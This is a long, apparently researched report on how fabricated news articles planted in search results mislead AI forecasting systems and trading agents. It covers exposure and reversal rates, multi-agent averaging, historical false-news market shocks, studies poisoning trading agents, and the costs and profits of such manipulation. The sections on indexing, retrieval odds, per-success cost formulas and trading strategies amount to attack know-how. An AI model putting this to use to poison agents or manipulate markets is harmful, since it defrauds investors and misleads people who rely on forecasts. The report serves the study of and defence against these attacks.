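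One of the five simple systems grades each passage and can discard any it judges incorrect, but it still reversed 84% of opposing stock forecasts, about the same as the others. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) provides some independent evidence that recent models are vulnerable to well-made fabrications. The seven models it tested reliably rejected plain misinformation but became unstable when shown false evidence that other models had repeatedly revised to resemble credible journalism.

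### Asking the models whether an article is fake

The models may not have been checking whether articles were false. To test this, Zhang and Stadie took 195 sets of five passages, each set containing one planted article, and showed every passage separately to four models. They gave the models the date and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

| Model | Planted articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
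|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

The models flagged nearly every planted article, but also almost half of the real news. All of it was about events after their training ended, so they had nothing in memory to check it against and could mistake a real surprise for an invented one.

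A flag is therefore weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.979/0.457, or about 2.1, so it only about doubles the odds that an article is fake. If one article in 100 is planted, a flagged article has only about a 2% chance of being planted. A forecaster that dropped every flagged article would lose much of the news it needs.

The models did better when they could compare passages. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they identified it 94% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Zhang and Stadie's statement that the models "cannot tell a fabricated article from genuine news" is therefore too strong. The models can rank passages by how suspicious they look, but they can't tell where to set the threshold for calling one fabricated. They may also be responding to style, since a language model wrote every planted article. A text detector placed about a third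 of the stock articles outside the range of genuine news.

Whatever ability the models had to detect invented events had little influence on their forecasts. In the forced tests, 95% of the forecasts from a system that searched once cited the invented event as a reason, and only 6% questioned whether it had happened. Yet the instructions warned that the evidence might be unreliable and told the model to weigh it critically.

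The forecasting prompt also listed a source for each passage, which for planted stock articles was an invented news wire. In Lu and Zhang's study, the publisher's name made no difference, but the model may never have seen it. Here, the models could see the unfamiliar source and usually followed the article anyway. Zhang and Stadie didn't repeat the test with a famous name, so the models may still give some weight to reputation.

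### Whether the search finds the article

Most of the systems that search once rarely found the planted article. On stock questions, four of them retrieved it in 2% to 4% of runs. The exception, which merged keyword and embedding search and then reranked the results, retrieved it in 15% of runs. That method ranks a text higher when it is about the exact company and event in the question.

How often this combined search found the planted article also depended on the other news that day. It found the article in 7% of runs in the June batch of stock questions and 29% in the July batch. On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, it found the article only 5% of the time, because the archive was full of genuine price reports that ranked higher. This coverage protected the forecasts by keeping the planted article out of the search results, but it didn't make the model more skeptical.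 The planted articles still reversed 88% of opposing forecasts on these questions when the researchers made sure the model saw them.

Going from one article to eight paraphrases raised exposure only from 21% to 28%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Paraphrases of one story match the same searches, so they mostly compete for the same few places in the results. Four articles that covered the invented event from different angles, such as its effect on earnings or on rival companies, raised exposure from 25% to 59%, since different searches could find different articles. The reversal rate rose from 26% to 42%, but with only 44 questions, that increase could be chance.

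Extra articles had a larger effect in Lu and Zhang's study, probably because its forecasters searched more and kept more of what they found, which left room for the additional articles.

The agents in the rebuilt AIA and Grok systems search for each question from many angles, so a single article is likely to match at least one query. On 60 stock questions, at least one AIA agent found the article in 88% of runs, and at least one of the Grok system's eight runs found it 90% of the time. The combined search found it 17% of the time on the same questions.

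These figures count a system as exposed if even one of its agents finds the article, so an exposure of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the agents read it. If ten agents searched independently, each would need only a 19% chance of finding the article for the system to reach 88%. Real agents search for similar things, so the average chance for each is probably higher than 19%.

### From exposure to reversal

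A system can reverse its forecast because it read the article or because of noise. For a system that searches once, the overall rate should be roughly

reversal rate = exposure × following + (1 − exposure) × noise

where "following" is the reversal rate when the article is forced into view. The table applies this to Zhang and Stadie's results, using the noise rates they measured for the combined search: 20% on stocks and 5% on prediction markets. The true noise is probably lower for the systems that average many forecasts.

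| System and questions | Following | Exposure | Calculated reversals | Measured reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, stocks | 80% | 17% | 30% | 33% |
| One search, sports | 51% | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| One search, politics | 88% | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| One search, economic | 83% | 28% | 27% | 30% |
| AIA, stocks | 54% | 88% | 50% | 33% |
| AIA, sports | 31% | 88% | 28% | 22% |
| AIA, politics | 63% | 98% | 62% | 63% |
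| AIA, economic | 62% | 89% | 56% | 46% |
| Grok system, stocks | 93% | 90% | 86% | 41% |
| Grok system, sports | 33% | 85% | 29% | 26% |
| Grok system, politics | 77% | 97% | 75% | 74% |
| Grok system, economic | 69% | 83% | 58% | 57% |

The calculation works well except for the rebuilt systems on stocks, where it predicts far too many reversals. This is probably because every agent read the article in the forced test, while perhaps only a few did in the normal test. There is plenty of real news about a large company, so a planted story may have reached only one of the ten agents. On politics, it probably reached most of them.

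Multiplying the preprint's headline figures of about 90% exposure and 74% to 82% reversals is therefore a poor way to estimate the danger to these systems. The measured rates are lower but still serious. On political questions, one article reversed 63% of the AIA system's opposing forecasts and 74% of the Grok system's, about twice the rate for the system that searched once.

On stocks, the AIA system and the simple one both reversed 33% of opposing forecasts, but for different reasons. The simple system seldom saw the article, so more than half of its reversals came from random variation between runs. The AIA system usually saw the article, and it averages ten forecasts, which removes much of that variation. When Zhang and Stadie reran a system that takes the median of eight forecasts and planted no article, only 9% of opposing forecasts reversed.

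### What averaging removes

Suppose the AIA system's clean forecast would be *y*, the planted article shifts every agent by *b*, and agent *i* also makes a random error *e*ᵢ. The average of *n* agents is then

*y* + *b* + (1/*n*) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ

Random errors tend to cancel, so the last term shrinks as agents are added. The shift *b* remains in full if every agent reads the article. If only some of them do, the average shifts by *b* times the fraction that read it.

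The forced tests on stocks fit this pattern. The planted article changed 60% of decisions in the simple system that searched once, 39% for a single AIA agent, and still 34% for the full AIA system. Most of the protection came from the amount each agent reads. The article was one passage in about 22 for an agent, compared with one in five for the simple system. Averaging ten agents reduced the share of changed decisions by only another five points.

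Even that protection depended on the model. With the three models Zhang and Stadie used most, the rebuilt AIA system reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts. With Grok 4.20 it reversed 96%, almost the same rate as a single call to that model. Grok 4.20 apparently gave the article so much weight that 20 other passages made no difference. This may be particular to stocks, since Grok 4.20 was no easier to mislead than the other models on prediction-market questions.

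The AIA system was hardest to move on sports, where the forced article reversed 31% of opposing forecasts. The article changed 21% of all the system's sports forecasts, compared with 7% for a genuine article, so Zhang and Stadie's description of the system as "barely moved" understates the effect.

### A supervisor that noticed the problem

In the AIA design, only the supervisor, which reviews the ten agents' reasoning, could catch a planted article. In 29% of the runs with a planted article, the supervisor wrote in its reasoning that the only source for the event was a single wire report or that other coverage did not mention it.

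This almost never changed the result, because the supervisor was confident enough to replace the average in only 10 of 300 forced runs. The confidence rule works badly here because a supervisor that can't confirm an event usually can't be confident that it is false either. It therefore reports medium or low confidence, and the system discards its forecast and uses an average that already includes the article's effect.

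Finding the planted article again can make the supervisor more confident. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor overruled the agents in 15 of 180 runs. Eleven of those changes moved the forecast toward the planted article, and in all 11 the supervisor's own searches had returned it. The supervisor may have treated the repeated article as confirmation, which would be a small case of circular reporting. There are too few cases to estimate how often this happens.

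Zhang and Stadie suggest, but do not test, a rule that discounts events reported by only one source. The rule would let the system use the doubts it already records, but it would also discount true stories that only one reporter has.

### Two false articles that contradict each other

An attacker might prefer to make a forecast useless rather than move it in a chosen direction. Zhang and Stadie expected that two false articles pointing opposite ways would leave the model unsure. They tested this on 41 stock questions with systems that search once.

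Without planted articles, 68% of the forecasts were too small to act on. That share fell to 31% with two contradictory articles, about the same as with one, and the typical forecast was nearly twice as large as without planted articles. The forecasts matched the first article's direction in 44% of cases, compared with 86% when that article appeared alone. The models mentioned the contradiction in 83% of their explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction.

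The order of the articles could change a forecast a great deal. For Texas Instruments, one false report described a huge supply contract with Apple and the other a federal antitrust lawsuit. GLM-5.3 Flash forecast a rise of 4.0% when the contract was listed first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit was listed first. This example is extreme, and across all the questions being listed first made a difference of only about nine percentage points.

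This failure to hedge may come partly from the prompt, which asked for a single expected return rather than a range. Someone who believed both reports would expect a more volatile share price, but could reasonably name a large number if one event seemed more important. The experiment included no yes-or-no questions, on which a model can express doubt by moving toward 0.5, so it doesn't show whether contradictory articles would make probability forecasts overconfident.

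In the AIA system, the two articles partly canceled each other out. Agents that chose opposite sides pulled the average back toward zero, and 61% of forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 76% without any planted article.

### A week ahead and a month ahead

The articles had less effect on forecasts further ahead. Zhang and Stadie used ForecastBench questions about 37 stocks, each asked for 7 days and 30 days ahead, and forced the article into view:

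| System | Reversals at 7 days | Reversals at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 72% | 54% |
| AIA | 53% | 38% |
| Grok system | 95% | 39% |

They don't test why the rate is lower at 30 days. One plausible cause is that a single event explains less of a share's movement over a month, because other news arrives and the first reaction has time to fade. A model that accounts for this should give the article less weight at 30 days. The size of the decline is uncertain, because with so few stocks the Grok system's 30-day rate could be anywhere from 17% to 61%.

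These results also apply only to stocks. A false report that a senator has resigned should affect a model's forecast on a 30-day question about the resignation as much as on a 7-day one, unless the model predicts that the report will be corrected.

### How close the copies are to the real systems

The rebuilt systems searched frozen archives of about 2,900 to 4,500 passages, each 220 words long. Ten agents that read about 22 passages each can cover up to 220 passages, or around 7% of a 3,000-passage archive, a far larger share than any system could read of the web. On the open web, the planted article would also compete with many more genuine reports and be ranked by a commercial search engine, so the 90% exposure rate is probably too high for a well-covered subject. It may be more accurate for a subject with only a handful of articles.

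The copies also left out parts of the originals. Bridgewater's system combined a commercial search service, which often returns a direct answer to a query instead of a list of passages, with an internal collection of high-quality news. An internal collection that excludes obscure outlets could considerably lower exposure to planted content. Alur and colleagues' published results came mainly from OpenAI's o3, an older model than any in the attack tests. Stadie was one of the AIA report's two lead authors, so a misunderstanding of the design is unlikely, but the copy still relied on the published description.

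Much less information was available about xAI's system. Bastani and colleagues published about one sentence describing it, so Zhang and Stadie had to choose details such as the limit of six searches themselves. Their copy had no access to X or the web and couldn't run code. Access to X could make the real system more exposed to planted content, or less exposed if users quickly dispute a false story.

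Zhang and Stadie describe both systems as top ForecastBench entries. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute named xAI among the leaders, but not Bridgewater. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the test in which the AIA Forecaster matched superforecasters used rounds that had already been resolved.

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the preprint or repeated its experiments. Lu and Zhang's study, which appeared at about the same time, comes closest to a replication. It also found that one article reverses many forecasts, but it didn't test large models or systems with many agents. Zhang and Stadie didn't try the attack on the live web because it would have required publishing false financial news. Without publishing anything, Bridgewater and xAI could measure their own exposure by adding a false article to the index their systems search, or estimate the effect of reading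 one by inserting it into the search results.

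## Fabricated news and automated trading

Zhang and Stadie avoided publishing false financial news, but hackers, careless publishers and paid stock promoters have published it, and there are records of how market prices moved afterward. More recently, researchers have fed false stories to language models that trade stocks based on the news. The stories easily change these trading agents' decisions, but the changes often cost the agents no money.

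### The hacked Associated Press tweet

At about 1:07 p.m. in New York on April 23, 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army posted "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured" from the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP). The Dow Jones index started falling within about a minute and soon lost roughly 140 points, or 1%. AP staff said the account had been hacked, and the White House press secretary told reporters that the president was fine. By about 1:13 the Dow had regained nearly all its losses.

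*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate that S&P 500 companies lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. That figure is the fall in each company's share price multiplied by all its shares, most of which nobody sold. The real losers were investors who sold near the bottom, while those who held on lost almost nothing.

People often blame trading algorithms for the fall. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) attribute it to automated systems that acted on one unverified headline, but they present no trading records. They acknowledge in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that they know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved.

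The main evidence that algorithms read the tweet is speed, since few people could read it, decide and place an order within seconds. But many programs, without reading any news, sell when prices fall or stop offering to buy when a market becomes volatile. A few fast human sellers could have triggered these programs. Telling the two explanations apart would require time-stamped orders that show which trader or program placed each one, and no public analysis of such data appears to exist.

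In 2000, before programs commonly traded on headlines, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Automation probably made the 2013 fall faster, but the Emulex case suggests that false news can cause a rapid fall without it.

### An old bankruptcy and a false tariff pause

United Airlines' parent company lost most of its market value for a few minutes on September 8, 2008, after a 2002 newspaper story about its bankruptcy was accidentally circulated as new. The story was still on a Florida paper's website, without its original date. Google's crawler listed it as new, and an investment newsletter then summarized it for Bloomberg's subscribers. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) reports that the shares fell by as much as 76% before Nasdaq halted trading.

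The shares recovered after the company's denial but still closed 11.2% lower. The economists estimated that the shares did not return to a normal range until the sixth trading session. The case also shows that an old story can look new if articles are dated by when a crawler saved them, as Lu and Zhang did.

US shares had been falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. On April 7, 2025, posts on X falsely claimed that his adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. On television that morning, Hassett had been asked about a pause but had not said this. CNBC broadcast the claim, Reuters repeated it citing CNBC, and the S&P 500 rose to more than 3% up on the day. The White House called the report fake news, and the gain disappeared within minutes.

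A forecaster checking the claim would have found it at two reputable outlets and might have counted them as separate confirmations, even though one was citing the other. A forecaster that trusts major publishers would also have accepted the AP tweet, and a detector of invented text would not have flagged the United story, which was an accurate report from 2002.

Two days after the false headline, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries other than China. A forecaster that raised its probability because of the false report would therefore have improved its Brier score.

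### Paid articles about small companies

These three cases involved famous names and quick denials. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2022), studied a less visible fraud, in which promoters secretly paid writers to praise stocks on investment sites such as Seeking Alpha. Their sample included about 170 articles known to be fraudulent from an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They also searched a much larger collection for wording associated with deception.

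The fraudulent articles increased trading by ordinary investors and raised share prices, mainly at small companies. The gains faded over months instead of minutes. When the SEC made the fraud public, investors also reacted less to honest articles on the same sites.

Like an AI forecaster, these human readers had little other reporting on small companies to check an article against, and no press secretary to correct the story within minutes.

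### What changes a trading agent's decision

Some brokers now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena.

For *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024. Given a stock's recent prices, some technical indicators and the news, the agent output buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. The study covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. In its main comparison, fabricated information changed the decision in 62% of 3,750 runs, while planted instructions to the model changed it in 14% of 3,000.

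The gap is slightly exaggerated because a quarter of the planted instructions were attempts to misuse tools that the agent didn't have. Without those, the rate for instructions is 16%. Random variation doesn't explain the result, since the agent made the same decision in all 150 repeat runs with nothing added. The researchers didn't test a placebo article, but the planted instructions partly serve as one, since they also added text to what the agent read and usually changed nothing.

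False reports of specific events changed 79% of decisions, while vaguer claims that the mood around a stock had shifted changed 51%. Two of the event reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time.

The agent also relied heavily on wording that made a report seem credible. In a small test on one stock, removing either the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to zero. Wang and Saxena contrast this with Lu and Zhang's finding that a publisher's name didn't affect a forecast. The results don't necessarily conflict, since Lu and Zhang's model may never have seen the publishers' names, while Wang and Saxena removed the source from the text itself.

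The effect also depended on the agent's trading instructions. False reports changed 70% of its decisions when the instructions were aggressive and 28% when they were conservative. The rate was zero when the agent already owned the stock, but only because it was about to sell anyway.

Stronger models were still vulnerable. GPT-5, released in 2025, changed its decision in 45% of cases on a set of the strongest attacks, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false report that the researchers labeled as adversarial, but changed 46% of its decisions when the same reports appeared as ordinary headlines. The result without labels is the relevant one, because an attacker wouldn't add them.

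### Teams of trading agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents, which might let one catch another's mistake. On a smaller set of attacks, Wang and Saxena found that the single agent changed 75% of its decisions, while a team of three analysts reporting to an aggregator changed only 9%. When the three analysts debated instead, the team changed 74%. The debate made the false story look like a consensus, and the agent placing the trades acted on it.

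Other tests make teams look less dependable. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested teams trading bitcoin and four large technology stocks on 61 days in early 2026. In one design, three analysts running on GPT-4.1 mini voted, and the researchers replaced a tenth of the articles that the news analyst read. They got the team to sell on 0.7% of the days when it would not otherwise have sold, and to buy on 44% of the days when it would not otherwise have bought.

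The difference comes from the other analysts' votes. On 45% of the days when the attackers wanted the team to buy, at least one of the other two analysts already favored buying, so one misled analyst could complete a majority. Majority voting therefore protects a team when the honest analysts agree, but much less when they are split.

### A changed decision and a loss of money

All of these success rates count changed decisions, which can lose money, make money or have no effect, depending on what the agent owns and how the price moves next. Three research groups compared returns with and without repeated false news. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for an agent trading about 100 US stocks for a month. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 60 days of bitcoin trading in 2023 and made small edits to genuine news that changed its meaning.

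| Attack | Decisions changed | Change in return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, false news and altered instructions | 27% | −1.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, false news only | 23% | +15.9 |
| Na and colleagues, team that votes | 44% | −12.0 |
| Na and colleagues, team with one final decision-maker | 24% | −4.0 |
| Wang and Saxena, repeated good news | Not reported | +13.1 |
| Wang and Saxena, repeated bad news | Not reported | −3.1 |
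| Yan and colleagues, invented crises and breakthroughs | Not reported | −6.3 |

In the AutoRedTrader test, the share of decisions an attack changed was a poor guide to the financial harm it did. The full attack changed 16 of 60 decisions and barely reduced the return. It also altered the agent's own instructions, which someone who can only publish news could not do. Without the altered instructions, the false news changed 14 decisions, and the agent earned much more than it had without an attack. The paper's 69% "exposure rate" is the share of retrieved items that were false, not the share of runs in which the agent saw one.

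Wang and Saxena's false good news made the agent buy during two months when most of the six stocks rose, so the agent gained on average. Most of that gain came from one company, Micron. The attack still exposed the owner to larger temporary losses, and the same purchases would have lost money in a falling market.

TradeTrap gives clearer evidence of harm. One trading agent earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% when Yan and colleagues added false stories, so the false stories more than canceled the benefit of reading the news. However, the test covered one month and left out trading fees. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with false news. The researchers describe it as less affected, but they don't report its return with genuine news, so how much the false news reduced its return is unknown.

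Na and colleagues also measured the effect of a single changed decision by altering one day at a time in a simulated $100,000 portfolio. An attacker with access to the final agent's input changed 97% of the decisions, but the typical change in final capital was $0. The simulation didn't allow bets on falling prices, so a decision to sell a stock that the portfolio didn't hold, for instance, had no effect. False news changed 20.5% of decisions and raised final capital by an average of $4 per attempt.

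In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) simulated 14 months of trading by a program that combined a price forecast with a language model's rating of each headline. They altered headlines on only one day, in ways that a person looking at the page could not see. The attack lowered the program's total return by about 3% on average, and its annual return by 17.7 percentage points in the worst case. The program stayed profitable, so its owner might never have noticed. This attacker has to control a headline that the program already reads, which is harder than publishing a new article.

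### Why simulated agents don't move prices

Most of these studies use a backtest, which replays recorded prices and calculates what an agent's trades would have earned. Those prices don't reflect the agent's own trades or anyone else's reaction to the invented news.

This can bias the results in either direction. If a thousand agents sold after the same false report, each would get a worse price than in the backtest. But an agent that sold before everyone else might avoid a temporary fall, and the backtest would not include that benefit.

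For *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market in which selling lowers the price. They first gave three models an unsourced report that a company was under SEC investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, the models nearly always sold the entire holding.

They also replayed the tweet from the 2013 AP hack. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases, while Luna almost always held, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. The lower rate with Obama's name apparently came from recall of the old hoax, which would not help Gemini with a new one.

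In the simulated market, a share is worth $100 and each agent holds 300. Other traders know the true value and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below it. Steady selling should therefore push the price down until

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

By the formula, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should lower the price by $2.50, close to the 2.6% fall in the simulation. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the false SEC report reaches about 373 of them, and they sell about 112,000 shares within four minutes, or 467 a second. The formula gives a fall of $5.80 at that rate, but the simulated price fell 9.6% on average, probably because each agent sold everything in a single order and some orders arrived close together.

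The price fell by at least 5% in every run with 400 agents acting at nearly the same time. When each agent made decisions on its own schedule, at intervals of one to ten minutes, only 13% of runs had a fall that large. The simulated stock was also thinly traded, so $12 million of selling had a large effect. The simulation shows that a false headline could cause a crash when similar agents trade the stock, but not how many real accounts would have to hold the same stock and react alike.

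### When a correction comes too late

The simulated price recovers within minutes because the other traders always know the true value. Real traders have to find it out, and some claims are much easier to check than others. Reporters inside the White House could see that there had been no explosion. If a fabricated story says a company is under secret investigation, the company can deny it, but investors may not believe the denial, and the investigators may refuse to comment.

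A quick correction protects investors who keep their shares and forecasters that search again before giving a final answer. It comes too late for investors who have already sold, and for forecasters that answer only once and search before the false story is corrected. It may also fail to reach systems that read stored copies of deleted pages, as some AI search tools do.

The effect of fabricated news also depends on how a question resolves. The AP tweet barely affected where the S&P 500 closed that day, so a forecast of the closing level could have recovered. But an event contract on whether the index would touch a certain level before the close could have settled during the drop, and the recovery would not have reversed it.

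## What a manipulator could gain and what it would cost

A manipulator who moves a forecast still has to turn the change into money or some other advantage. Depending on the plan, the manipulator needs other traders to follow the forecast, a forecaster to bet on it, a client to act on it, or a tournament to score it.

### Who would want to move a forecast

In the most familiar plan, a trader buys event contracts, plants an article that makes the event look more likely to AI forecasters, and sells at a higher price to people or programs that follow the forecast. The plan can work even if the event never happens, but the followers have to trade enough to move the price, and the trader has to sell before someone corrects the story. False press releases have moved ordinary markets this way. Zhang and Stadie cite a fraudulent 2021 release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency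 Litecoin, which rose about 30% before Walmart denied it.

A trader can also bet against a forecaster that trades on its own forecasts, as FutureSearch does. Suppose the trader thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a planted article raises the forecaster's estimate to 60%. The trader can sell the forecaster contracts at 20 cents and profit if the event doesn't happen. This plan needs only one misled buyer, but other traders can see the same high bid and may sell to the forecaster first.

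A misled forecaster may also bet more than it otherwise would. One standard rule, the Kelly criterion, stakes this share of a bettor's money on a contract:

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *p* is the forecast and *c* is the price in dollars. At a price of 10 cents, a forecast of 0.15 calls for 6% of the money and a forecast of 0.60 calls for 56%. Many bettors deliberately stake less than the rule recommends, and a cap on each position would limit the loss further.

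Companies, campaigns and governments may care more about influencing a decision than winning a bet. A company could plant a story that makes a bank's forecaster expect a competitor to default, so that the bank refuses the competitor a loan. A state could try to make another government underestimate the chance of an attack. A campaign might try to move a market price to make its candidate look viable to donors, including those who never trade. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026), a partnership with Dow Jones puts Polymarket's probabilities in the Wall Street Journal and Barron's. The gain from changing a decision isn't limited by how many contracts a market can absorb, but the manipulator has to know which decisions rest on which forecasts, and outsiders seldom know that.

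Tournament entrants and companies that sell forecasts might want to damage a rival's record, but this would probably take a lot of work. In a tournament with 500 questions, an entrant might want to worsen a rival's average Brier score by 0.017, the gap between superforecasters and the best AI system in January 2026. Moving one forecast from 0.15 to 0.85 on an event that doesn't happen adds 0.70 to that question's score, so the entrant would need to do this about 12 times. If each forecast moved only from 0.15 to 0.35, the entrant would need to move 85 of them. Any planted article that happened to point toward the real outcome would improve the rival's score.

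### What planting an article costs

Writing the content is the cheapest step. A language model can draft a news story for pennies, although making it fit the real news takes more care. Zhang and Stadie used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draft 230 articles for prediction-market questions. Of these, 188 passed their checks and a human review, some after redrafting. An attacker could accept lower standards, but the story might then conflict with genuine reports.

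Publishing can be cheap too. Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts from a Chinese vendor for $14. Getting the story indexed and ranked is harder because it depends on a site that search engines already visit and rank highly. An attacker can build or buy such a site and spread the cost over many questions, but a site caught publishing one fabrication may be of little use for the next.

The attacker also risks losing the proceeds. In 2015, a false takeover offer for Avon, filed in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database, raised the company's share price by 20%. Zhang and Stadie cite the commission's announcement that it had frozen the profits.

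Most attempts fail at some step, so the cost of one article understates the cost of one success. The expected cost is

cost per moved forecast = total cost / [P(indexed) × P(retrieved) × P(followed)]

where each probability assumes that the step before it succeeded. Zhang and Stadie measured the last two. They did not measure indexing, because they put their articles straight into an archive. Guerra and colleagues' results with AI search tools suggest that P(indexed) could be close to one on an established site and close to zero on a new site left for crawlers to find. It may differ for the commercial news services that some forecasters search.

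As a made-up example, suppose planting an article costs $500 and the article has a 50% chance of being indexed. With the rates that Zhang and Stadie measured on political questions, the formula gives a cost per reversed forecast of about $3,400 for a system that searches once and $1,600 for the rebuilt AIA Forecaster. The AIA system is less likely to follow a planted article it has read, but misleading it costs about half as much because it is much more likely to find the article.

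The formula wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. If a forecaster's search service doesn't cover the attacker's site, a second article there will fail for the same reason as the first. Successes are also correlated, because several forecasters that use the same search service may all find the same article, which would lower the cost per forecast. A trader may also profit from a movement too small to count as a reversal.

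### An invented trade

A reversed forecast isn't yet a profit. Here is a made-up trade on a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. A trader buys 10,000 contracts at 10 cents each, for $1,000, and plants an article. With probability 0.4, the price rises to 16 cents and the trader sells. Otherwise the trader gives up and sells at 9 cents. The expected gain per contract is

0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 cents

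or $180 for the whole position, before fees. If planting the article costs $500, the trader should expect to lose $320.

A position ten times as large would gain $1,800 on average and leave $1,300 after the planting cost. But this assumes that the trader can buy 100,000 contracts without raising the price and sell them without lowering it. Suppose instead that each contract moves the price against the trader by *λ* cents, and that the price recovers between the purchase and the sale. The average contract then loses *λN*/2 on the way in and the same on the way out, and the expected gain from *N* contracts, in cents, is

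*N*(1.8 − *λN*)

The gain is largest when *N* is 0.9/*λ*, where it equals 0.81/*λ* cents. For that to cover the article's $500 cost, a manipulator must be able to buy about 62,000 contracts before the price rises by one cent. In a thinner market, no position can cover the cost, because each contract beyond 0.9/*λ* reduces the gain.

The 40% chance is also a high estimate. For the trade to work, the article must be indexed and retrieved, the model must change its forecast, and other traders must act on that forecast. With the invented 50% chance of indexing, the combined chance of the first three steps is 31% for the AIA system on political questions and 15% for a system that searches once. If the overall chance is below one in seven, the trade loses money on average, even if the article costs nothing.

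Betting against the misled forecaster does better in this example. Selling 10,000 contracts at 20 cents when the true chance is 10% earns $1,000 on average. If the forecast doesn't move, nobody buys at that price and the trader loses only the planting cost. With the same 40% chance of success, the expected gain is $400, which is still less than the article costs, and the trader has to set aside $8,000 to cover the possible payout. The forecaster also has to buy that many contracts. FutureSearch's portfolio was about $100,000, spread over many questions.

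### How much the market can absorb

Traders exchanged $28.4 billion on Polymarket and $24.4 billion on Kalshi between January 2024 and March 2026, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026). But *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the largest 1% of Polymarket events account for 64% of its volume. The obscure questions on which a planted article can most easily sway a forecast are mostly among the other 99%, which share the remaining 36%.

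Volume also overstates how much a manipulator could trade. It includes every trade over a market's life, while the invented trader needs enough buyers on one afternoon. A market with $1 million of volume over six months may have very little available to trade near the current price at any moment.

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) estimates trading costs from a large set of Polymarket trades. For politics, the median of one standard measure, roughly half the gap between the buying and selling prices, is 0.0152. If that figure is in dollars, buying a contract and later selling it costs a trader about 3 cents. The invented trade allows only 1 cent for this, and the extra 2 cents would turn its expected gain into a small loss. Trading probably costs less than this median in busy markets, and may also cost less for contracts priced as low as 10 cents.

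The same database covers about a million markets, of which 94% concern sports, crypto or price movements and only 2% concern politics. Zhang and Stadie's planted articles had their largest effect on politics and their smallest on sports, so the attack works best on a small minority of markets, though not necessarily a small share of the money. Some of these markets are still worth attacking. Zhang and Stadie took 188 of their 308 prediction-market questions directly from Polymarket and Kalshi, with minimum volumes of $50,000 for sports, $30,000 for politics and economics, and $5,000 for markets on Kalshi. Their high reversal rates therefore don't come only from questions that nobody trades.

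The automated share of this trading is harder to establish. In the Polymarket database, 1% of the addresses that post offers account for 84% of the volume traded against such offers. These traders look like professionals running software, but one can't tell from an address whether a person or a program controls it. The share that matters to a manipulator is smaller, because many trading programs respond only to prices, and a planted article affects those programs only after somebody else has traded on it.

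Planted articles are too slow to affect some of the fastest markets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies Polymarket contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over periods as short as five minutes. Few search engines could index a story in that time. By March 2026, daily trading in these contracts had reached $30 to $40 million. The study's evidence of manipulation concerns the prices that settle the contracts and comes mostly from Bitcoin, which has by far the most trading.

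### Tampering with the sources that settle bets

Bettors and others have tried, or appear to have tried, to manipulate information for money. The targets in the three cases below were resolution sources, not AI forecasters.

The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the war in Ukraine. In November 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. According to the market-data site Struct's copy of the rules, the answer was yes if the map showed any part of one road intersection in red by the deadline. A later loss of control would not change that, so a brief error on the map was enough to produce a yes.

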